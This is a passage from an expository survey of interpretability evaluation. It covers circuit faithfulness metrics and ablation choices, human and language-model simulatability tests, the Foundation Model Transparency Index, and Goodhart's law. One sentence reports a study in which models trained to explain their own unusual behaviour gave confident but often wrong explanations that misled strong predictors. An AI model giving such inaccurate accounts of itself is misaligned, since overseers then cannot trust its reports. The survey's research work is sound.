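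If M is a measure of how well the model does the task, the formulas for necessity and sufficiency are

necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(full model)

Suppose either of two attention heads can produce a model's full logit difference of 4 on its own. Each head then has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because ablating it alone changes nothing. If the model instead needs both heads, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The usual faithfulness score measures only sufficiency, so in the first case it would be perfect for either head and wouldn't show that the model can do without it.

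The formulas are meaningful only if M is zero when the ability is absent. Suppose a model picks the right one of two names 90% of the time, and ablating the circuit reduces it to guessing, at 50%. The circuit is completely necessary, but the formula gives a necessity of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. If M is the logit difference instead, guessing corresponds to 0 and the necessity is 1. Subtracting 50% from both accuracies, to account for guessing, also gives 1.

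A different problem is that specificity depends on the control behaviours used. Specificity is the size of the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total of its effects on the target and the controls. If the effect is 2 on the target and 0.5 on each of two controls, specificity is 2/3, or 0.67. With six such controls it is 2/5, or 0.40, although the circuit hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between circuits tested on the same controls.

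Networks can also react to an ablation in ways that distort all these scores. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that later components partly compensate when researchers ablate attention heads, so a necessary head may seem unnecessary. They also describe the opposite problem in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The immediate effect seems to come partly from the shock to other regions, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on the silenced region.

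The five dimensions improve on a single score, especially because Barez and colleagues ask for comparisons with random components and for tests under different seeds and settings. But their formulas don't specify the replacement value, referring only to "reference" activity. Two teams could follow the framework and get different sufficiency scores for the same circuit if one used zeros and the other averages. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and acknowledge that its metrics are not the only correct ones.

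### Making the assumptions explicit

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that better scores can't solve the problem alone. Papers on circuits usually make causal claims, such as that certain heads produce a behaviour. A high score supports such a claim only under certain assumptions, which Lin and Liu want every paper to list. For the indirect-object circuit, these include that the circuit contains all the pathways involved in the task, that the ablation doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu also want authors to test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

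Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that papers don't do this already. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two, and three more did so with some caveats. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers. Again, none had such a section, and between 19 and 26 used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

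The larger audit is weak evidence. Its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions, which would normally be in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take the low figure as a sign that papers are unclear, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it. The audit of ten papers used the main texts, but only one person coded them, and the sample was hand-picked. Lin and Liu accept that neither audit shows how common the problem is.

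Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but none of the three assumptions they list for this kind of study mentions the replacement value. Wang and colleagues could have disclosed all three and still left out a choice that greatly affects their score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Position*, come closer to what is needed. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and the kind of intervention that defines it. In their view, ablating a circuit shows an effect "for the chosen ablation" but doesn't show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

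Hu and colleagues similarly argue that an ablation can show that a head matters for a task, but not what it contributes. To find that out, researchers need to state what they think the head does and derive a prediction that other accounts don't share. For example, if a head signals which name occurs twice, then giving it the activity from a sentence in which Mary occurs twice should make the model answer "John". Hu and colleagues support their advice with cases from neuroscience and machine learning, but they haven't tested whether researchers who follow it reach better conclusions. Still, a prediction like this one can fail even for a circuit with a score of 100%, so checking it tests something the score doesn't measure.

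### Does the choice of method matter once it is stated?

One could argue that none of this is a problem as long as researchers report their methods. On this view, scores of 87% with one ablation and over 100% with another measure different things, much as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do for explanations of single decisions. The networks built with Tracr support this view, because the methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the ablation matched the circuit they were meant to find. So does *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences. It compared four ways of altering the input and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

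This defence works for a single, carefully worded claim. But researchers also use faithfulness scores to compare circuits, and the scores in the seven papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed can't be compared, since no two used the same method. Rescoring all the circuits with one method would solve this only if other suitable methods ranked them the same way.

Geng and colleagues' results suggest that faithfulness scores often disagree about which circuit is better. When they compared pairs of circuits edited from the published indirect-object circuit, scores based on resampling chose the worse circuit in 6.1% of pairs, and scores based on averages did so in 24.7%. This gap is hard to explain by saying that the two scores answer different questions, since Miller and colleagues recommend both resampled and average values because both remove what varies between prompts and keep what is constant.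 If two methods meant for the same purpose rank circuits differently, at least part of the difference is measurement error.

For some pairs of circuits, there may be no fact about which is more faithful, just as programmers may decline to say which of two programs is more complex. A cautious evaluator would call one circuit better only if it scores higher with every ablation that suits the stated question. For the choice between "Mary" and "John", it would have to score higher both when ablated activations are replaced with averages and when they are replaced with resampled values. A circuit that scores higher with only one of these may just be less disrupted by that kind of replacement.

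## Tests of whether people can predict the model

An explanation can get a high faithfulness score without anyone reading it. But developers usually offer explanations for people to use, for example to notice when a model is about to misjudge a loan application. Researchers can therefore test many interpretability scores by checking whether people do better at such tasks when they receive explanations with better scores.

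### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 many researchers declared a class of models, such as short lists of rules, interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought this relied too much on intuition. They sorted evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
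|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | People predict what a model will output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | A researcher counts the features a model uses |

The third level takes the least effort, but it depends on work at the other two. Counting features is a reasonable way to score interpretability only if someone has shown that people better understand models with fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. They also accept proxies for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical.

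Most scores for attributions, latents and circuits are at the third level. A high score alone is therefore no evidence that an explanation helps anyone, though the scores may still measure faithfulness well.

Researchers seldom collect that evidence. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" in their titles or abstracts. Only 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which had evaluated their methods with users. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and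 many only asked participants whether a method seemed explainable.

Goel and Weber (2026) reviewed proposed measures in *Measuring Interpretability* and found that none measures interpretability directly; each quantifies some aspect associated with it. In an earlier paper with the same title, Goel and Weber (2025) validated their own measure against two widely shared beliefs: that deep learning is less interpretable than decision trees, and that models become less interpretable as they use more features. A measure that contradicted both beliefs would be suspect, but the beliefs also need testing with people.

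### Two kinds of prediction test

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs. In a forward simulation test, people see a new input and predict the output. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input together with the model's output, and predict what the model will do with an altered version of that input. Researchers give people explanations and measure the gain over a baseline:

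gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If people predict 68% of outputs without explanations and 75% with them, the gain is 7 percentage points.

The 75% alone would be weak evidence about the explanations. If a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, someone who knows nothing about the model but can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict about 90% of its outputs. The "empathy" tests of the 1950s had the same fault. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by choosing test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. A person who always gives the correct label then scores 50%.

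Explanations can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. One popular method, LIME, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input, and its explanation includes a predicted probability. Anyone who sees this explanation for a test input can read off the likely output. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in forward tests by showing people explanations for one set of inputs and testing them on another.

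They compared five explanation methods on film reviews and on records used to predict people's incomes. Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 usable responses. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the same predictions again.

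Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points on the income records, and a method that compares each input with a typical example raised it by 9.53 points in counterfactual tests. But the two main breakdowns of the data contain 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one of them would be significant even if no method worked, so both gains are tentative. The results also don't rule out that the other methods help, since most of the margins of error were between 8 and 11 points.

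### Clear models and missed mistakes

Predicting a model is rarely the user's real goal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether being able to predict a model goes together with other things people want from an interpretable model. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

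The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw a model with eight features. Within each group, half saw the formula (the "clear" condition) and half saw only its predictions (the "black box" condition). Participants in a fifth condition had no model. The two models made the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from the presentation.

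For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers compared three outcomes:

- **Simulation.** People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately.
- **Following good advice.** On ordinary apartments, these people stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people with the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better to copy the model.
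- **Correcting mistakes.** One invented apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer affected how well they corrected mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected less when there was no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one.

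Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloads people with information, so they overlook what is odd about the apartment. The fourth experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a warning about the bathrooms should help no matter why people overlooked them. That experiment also used only the two-feature model, which gives people very few numbers to take in. People might instead overlook what is odd because they trust a formula they can follow.

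Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for treating understandability as one attribute that makes people better at several tasks. If it were, a change that helps people predict a model shouldn't make them worse at catching its errors. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether people catch errors. The experiments used a single linear model, a familiar task and lay people, so experts might behave differently.

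The experiments also partly support the belief that more features make a model less interpretable. In the first two, people found the clear eight-feature model the hardest to predict, even compared with the black boxes. Showing people a model's formula therefore doesn't always help them predict it.

### Do more faithful explanations help more?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared a formal score with human performance directly. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied photographs with a network's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its outputs for new photographs without maps. The score for a method is

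utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

averaged over three rounds. In the first round on photographs of dogs and wolves, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 77.6% of outputs and people without maps predicted 55.7%, a ratio of 1.39.

Colin and colleagues tested each person in only one condition. Hase and Bansal had always tested people first without explanations and then with them, so practice might explain part of the participants' gains. Colin and colleagues also included a null model, in which one group saw maps of visually striking areas made without using the network.

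| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, which a map can show clearly. Three methods helped significantly with this task and three helped with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. None helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not what it detects in them. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters.

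They then compared utility with a deletion score, which is closely related to AOPC computed by removing the most important pixels first. Faithfulness on this score predicted utility poorly. On the wolf and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the correlation as negative for both.

With only six methods per task, this is weak evidence that faithfulness makes maps less useful, but better evidence that a high deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map. The score may still measure faithfulness, since a perfectly accurate map could be too complicated to learn from. It may also contain a lot of measurement error, as Tomsett and colleagues found for similar scores, which would weaken its correlation with anything else.

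### Convincing explanations

Language models can explain their answers in words, and these explanations often sound reasonable. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether they help people predict other answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The test counts how often such expectations are correct:

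precision = correct predictions / follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84% on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. As a check, the researchers took questions that models had originally answered correctly and made the models justify answers they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score does respond to a large difference in quality. But the study has no baseline without explanations, and readers might have predicted many of the same answers from general knowledge. The 81–84% therefore doesn't measure how much the explanations helped.

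People also rated each explanation's plausibility, judging its facts and logic. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.012 with precision. Different raters' scores correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings can't easily explain the low correlation with precision. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that students' ratings of an explanation predicted whether they would answer correctly, although their data did not rule out a gain in accuracy of about 5 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale.

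These results support the objection that people reward explanations for being convincing. But the objection applies much less to testing what people can do than to asking for their opinions. A convincing but wrong explanation lowers a person's score on a prediction test if the test includes cases where the explanation leads to the wrong answer.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. Some have changed the definition of simulatability to allow this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes simulatability as a kind of faithfulness test in which the predictor is either a person or a language model. Under that definition, a language model's score counts as simulatability itself, not just as a proxy for human performance. Researchers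 still need to know whether the two kinds of predictor agree before they can use that score to judge whether the explanations would help people.

In an early comparison, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues found modest agreement between human experts and language models trained as predictors. The rank correlation was 0.53 for whether an explanation gave away the answer, but only 0.29 for scores of how much the explanation helped. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) nevertheless describes the agreement as "moderate to high", which fits 0.53 better than 0.29. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still cites an "established positive correlation" with human evaluation as the reason for using a trained model instead of people.

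Chen and colleagues made a more encouraging comparison. They measured agreement on individual predictions with Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so the researchers used it as the predictor for the second task. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people on the first task, but people agreed so little on the second that matching them is a low standard.

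Agreement on individual predictions also doesn't show that people and language models benefit from the same explanations. Suppose a person and a language model give the same prediction on 90 of 100 questions, and an explanation would change the prediction on only five. The two could disagree on all five and still agree on 90. A better test would measure how much several explanation methods improve predictions, once with people and once with the language model, and compare how the methods rank in each case.

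*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, describes a two-phase test to measure the gain from an explanation. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, first without an explanation and then with one. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues also compared predictions with and without explanations, and found that explanations hardly changed what language models predicted.

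In one study, four language models predicted how a classifier would label texts, such as short biographies by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half the test cases. Some of the language models scored above 0.7 on several collections of texts when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. Always giving the correct class would score 0.5, so these models must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs. Explanations added little to these scores. A relevant description of the class "dentist" ("teeth, board-certified") led to the same average score as an irrelevant one ("Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor").

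One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that general knowledge is not enough to predict the classifier's output. Poché and colleagues tried this with an explanation designed to reveal only that Class_0 means "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier works. It scored higher than every real method of the same type. They recommend using it as a baseline, including more of the classifier's mistakes, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge.

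The language models in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Stronger ones might use explanations better, but a stronger predictor can also reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour and tested the explanations on five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The trained explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they helped the weak predictors and misled the strong ones. A researcher with only a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked. Without a test on people, nobody can tell which predictor is the better substitute for them.

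### Which people, and what they understand

Results from tests with people also vary. GradCAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves but didn't help with foxes, and a student may need a different explanation from a doctor. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems (2025)*, a review of user studies, found that systems for novices should aim at responsible use, acceptance and usability, while those for data experts should aim at performance. It also found that these studies lack validation and standardization.

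This variation rules out a single human score for an explanation method, but it doesn't make human tests invalid. Messick argued that validity belongs to a particular use of a score. If so, researchers should expect to validate a method separately for loan officers and for engineers. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to reduce this work by recording how well many methods do on many real tasks, then looking for features the tasks share, such as how much time people have. A result from an emergency ward might then apply to other urgent decisions. They acknowledged that collecting the data would be expensive.

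A harder objection is that people can predict a model without understanding it. A participant might match each new photograph to the most similar one from training and copy its label. Researchers can make this less effective by changing the inputs, for example by swapping the usual backgrounds of huskies and wolves. Someone who has learned that the network relies on snow will still predict its label correctly, but someone who matches animals by their looks will fail.

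Even a perfect score on such a test shows only that a person understands the model's behaviour. That may be enough for a loan officer, but a researcher may want to know how the network produces it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny network that all compute XOR perfectly, so someone could predict every output correctly and still be wrong about which circuit the network uses.

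## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can study a model only as far as its developer lets them, so disclosure needs its own score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) introduced one for companies that build foundation models, which are large models, such as GPT-4, that other people adapt to many uses. Its team, initially from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has published three editions, in which companies have scored between 12 and 95 out of 100.

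### How the index works

Each edition has 100 indicators, grouped into three domains. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether a company discloses a particular fact. The examples and averages below come from the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Domain | Indicators in 2023 | Indicators in 2025 | Example: does the company disclose... | Average points in 2025 |
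|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (data, labour, computing power) | 32 | 34 | the energy used in the final training run? | 9.2 |
| Model (properties, abilities, risks) | 33 | 30 | which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks? | 13.8 |
| Downstream (distribution, use, effects) | 35 | 36 | how use of the model varies by region? | 17.8 |

The researchers pick each company's flagship model and collect evidence about it. In 2023 they used only documents that companies had published. Since 2024 they have asked each company for a report that answers all 100 questions, and they publish these reports. Two researchers independently score each answer 0 or 1 and settle disagreements by discussion. The company then sees its scores and can respond before the researchers add up its final total.

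The last step now changes scores much more than it did in 2023. That year, eight companies contested 8.75 scores each on average and gained 1.25 points. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average total rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of its final value. A company's total therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into the process, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

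### Three editions

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest | 12 | 33 | 14 |
| Highest | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who prepared the reports | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Agreement between raters | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The 2024 edition kept the original indicators, so easier questions do not explain the rise from 37 to 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports gains of 6–7 points in every domain. Much of the rise came from the new procedure, in which the researchers asked companies for reports. Companies used these reports to disclose new information to the public on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

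The fall to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret because only 9 indicators stayed exactly the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The set of companies also changed, and this explains most of the fall. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the whole index. The five companies that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The 6-point drop could reflect stricter questions as well as greater secrecy. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, had also stopped preparing their own reports.

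Companies that prepared a report in 2025 averaged 54 points, and those that didn't averaged 25. Part of the gap arises because researchers can't find facts that a company has never published, but secretive companies may also be less willing to write reports. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only through something public, such as downloadable weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, against 3.5 for the others. Since a smaller gap remains, both explanations are probably right.

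Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the average scores. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. Other losses have a different cause. Mistral lost its point for open weights because the researchers scored a different flagship model, which Mistral had chosen not to release for download.

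### Coverage and agreement

Because the index is formative, its indicators don't have to correlate. Anthropic's 2025 scores of 100% on acceptable use policy and 0% on computing power therefore don't indicate a fault in the index.

Choosing indicators by their correlations would even harm the index. No company in 2025 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. An indicator on which everyone scores 0 can't correlate with anything, so the designer of a psychological questionnaire would probably drop it. But readers need to know the overlap to judge whether a model solved the test problems or had been trained on them. The indicator belongs in the index because of its content, and the finding that every company scored 0 on it is one of the more useful results.

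Content validity here means that the 100 questions cover what a company ought to disclose. The team drew them from research on data, labour, energy, risk and other subjects, and for 2025 it had an advisory board and outside researchers review them. New questions on synthetic data and on the protocols that AI agents use kept the coverage up to date but made scores less comparable across years, which is unavoidable when an index tracks a changing industry.

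Two people who apply the scoring rules to the same evidence usually reach the same result. Raters agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 after correcting for chance agreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4%, which still leaves about 11 initial disagreements per company. Discussion resolved these, but a gap as small as the one between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 deserves little weight.

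High agreement also doesn't show that the evidence is complete. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that people had found for 8. The team used both sets of findings, but the 2023 edition had relied on human searches alone. The raters also don't check whether a company's statements are true.

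### Choosing the weights

Adding up 100 points looks neutral, but it involves a judgement about what matters. Take two invented developers with these percentages in three domains:

| | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Equal weights | Downstream counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 50 | 48.3 | 48.75 |

With equal weights, A is ahead. If downstream counts twice, A gets (80 + 40 + 2 × 30) / 4 = 45 and B gets (45 + 50 + 2 × 50) / 4 = 48.75. B moves ahead as soon as the downstream weight is more than 1.25 times each of the others, even though neither developer has disclosed anything new. No measurement could settle which weight is correct. A reader could reasonably prefer A out of concern about how companies obtain their data, or B out of interest in how people use the models.

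The same thing happens with the real scores. Wan and colleagues also report percentages for 15 large groups of indicators. If each group counts equally, Amazon scores higher than Google (42% to 40%) and Meta higher than DeepSeek (37% to 33%), which reverses their order in the totals. The 15 groups leave out 11 of the indicators, which may account for part of the change.

Some comparisons hardly depend on the weights. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI didn't, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic didn't, for disclosing its policy on deleting data and its rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI would rank higher only if those two disclosures counted for more than the other 13 combined. Google and Amazon are much closer. Google earned 10 points that Amazon didn't, and Amazon earned 8 that Google didn't. A reader who rejects equal weights can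 therefore still accept Anthropic's lead over OpenAI but has little reason to accept Google's lead over Amazon.

The designers also set weights when they decide how finely to divide a topic. In 2025, twelve indicators concern how companies acquire data, five concern acceptable use policies, and two concern the amount of computing power. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) single out computing power in *AI leaders say they want transparency* as a figure that companies should have to publish, because it is needed to understand what drives AI progress. For a reader who wants to understand that progress, two points out of 100 are far too few for computing power.

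### Disclosure without understanding

The word "transparency" can also refer to how well people understand a model's decisions, but Bommasani and colleagues explicitly exclude this meaning. Their index covers what companies disclose about their practices, and none of the 2025 indicators concerns whether anyone can explain why a model produced a particular output.

A company could therefore score 100 with a model whose workings nobody understands. If its researchers found out exactly how the model does a task but kept the result secret, the company would earn no points for it.

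Disclosure helps researchers understand models. The studies of circuits and sparse autoencoders in GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama needed access to the models' internal activity, which outside researchers get mainly from open weights. But access doesn't guarantee understanding, and the index doesn't measure how far this research has succeeded. A buyer who wants an explanation for each refused loan learns very little from a developer's total score.

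### Does a high score predict anything useful?

Transparency has different uses for different people. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what information companies should publish, who it is for, and which decisions it might inform. An outside auditor, for example, wants to know whether the published material is enough to check a company's claims.

Wan and colleagues don't test whether higher scores go with more successful audits. Their closest evidence is how many companies disclosed details of their evaluations. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to reproduce them. Only IBM released these for its risk evaluations, and no company released them for evaluations of the measures meant to reduce those risks. Five companies named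 the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

These counts can't validate the total, because they are among the 100 points that make it up. They also record only whether a company gave outsiders the means to check something, not whether anyone did or what they found. But they show that an auditor shouldn't rely on the total. OpenAI, with a total of 35, was among the five companies that named outside risk evaluators, while Writer, which came second with 72, was not. OpenAI also did better than Writer on the indicators for risks (60% to 40%) and for measures to reduce them (80% to 40%). Writer's lead comes largely from subjects such as data, computing power and usage.

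To test directly whether the total score is useful to auditors, researchers could give several audit teams only the published material on each model and count how many of the company's reported results they can reproduce. If the total is useful, the teams should reproduce more results for companies with higher totals. The scores on reproducibility and risk might well predict the number of results reproduced better than the total does.

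The EU's AI Act offers another test of the index because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores from 2026. They aligned the 2025 indicators with the EU's template, so the scores for data should rise if companies comply fully. If those scores stayed flat, either the companies would have failed to comply fully or the scoring would have missed their disclosures. A rise would show that the index responds to disclosure, but it would not show that the disclosures help anyone.

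### Thin answers and unequal facts

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had set a low bar. They usually rounded half-points up and read unclear documents generously. A company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". Wan and colleagues considered such answers useless, and in 2025 they required a list of the abilities the company had specifically trained the model for.

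They relaxed another rule, however. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. Such a developer can now earn the point by saying so and naming the party that has the figure. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer generally gets the point for explaining that. This is fair to the developer, but the reader still doesn't learn the figure.

The scores for usage data suggest how much this can matter. Writer received all five points and IBM four, although Wan and colleagues report that both companies said they lack information on how much their customers use the models and for what. Anthropic received three, although it had published an analysis of a million conversations and Wan and colleagues call it a leader on this subject. These scores seem clearly out of order as a measure of how much the public can learn about use. They make more sense as a measure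 of candour, meaning whether a company has said what it knows and doesn't know. Reporting "disclosed", "not available to the company" and "withheld" separately would distinguish candour from how much the public can learn.

Yes-or-no scoring also gives the same score to disclosures that differ in detail. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training a model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPUs. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors for a newer model, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. Both answers received the point, though the second is less precise. A company that discloses almost enough for a point gets a 0, the same as one that discloses nothing.

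Bommasani and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that binary scores leave less room for subjective judgement, and that they recovered some of the detail by dividing complex subjects into several indicators. The trade-off is reasonable, since a scale from 0 to 5 would probably lower agreement between raters. But high agreement on whether answers pass a threshold doesn't show that passing answers are equally informative. The team publishes the evidence and reasons for every score, so readers can check the answers they care about.

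### Developers that release their weights

People could object that the index is unfair to open-weight developers. Once a company lets anyone download its model, it can't easily monitor how people use it, so a third of the indicators may cover facts the company has no way to collect. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the company can still explain what it does and doesn't monitor, and that the services distributing the model could share data with it. Their results partly support this. In 2023, open developers averaged 49% on the downstream indicators, compared with 43% for closed ones.

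The opposite complaint is that releasing the weights earns only one point directly, although it lets outsiders test the model in ways they couldn't with documents alone. DeepSeek released its weights and scored 32, while Google kept its weights private and scored 41. Wan and colleagues answer that openness and transparency differ because a company can release weights without disclosing where its data came from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports this distinction. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the information about data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

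Open developers still outscored closed ones in 2025, averaging 50 against 35, but the open average falls to 39 without IBM's score of 95. The index therefore doesn't show that developers who release weights generally disclose much more. A researcher who needs to examine a model's internal activity learns more from the single indicator for open weights than from the total score.

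## What happens when a score becomes a target

Companies in the transparency index know all 100 questions in advance, and a thin answer can earn the same point as a full one. Any rewarded score creates a similar temptation. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Marilyn Strathern later wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* traces both and explains that Strathern was writing about universities. Researchers who know that their jobs depend on publication counts change what they produce, and their managers change what they regard as good research.

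### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart needs no bad intentions. Suppose a researcher scores many explanation methods for faithfulness, and each score S is the method's true quality Q plus an independent error E:

S = Q + E

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, a method that scores s above the average has an expected quality of

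s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

above the average. With equal variances the fraction is 1/2, so a method that scores 2 above the mean is on average only 1 above it in quality. The rest is luck. The fraction is the reliability of the score, so a reliability of 0.75 would raise the expected quality to 1.5.

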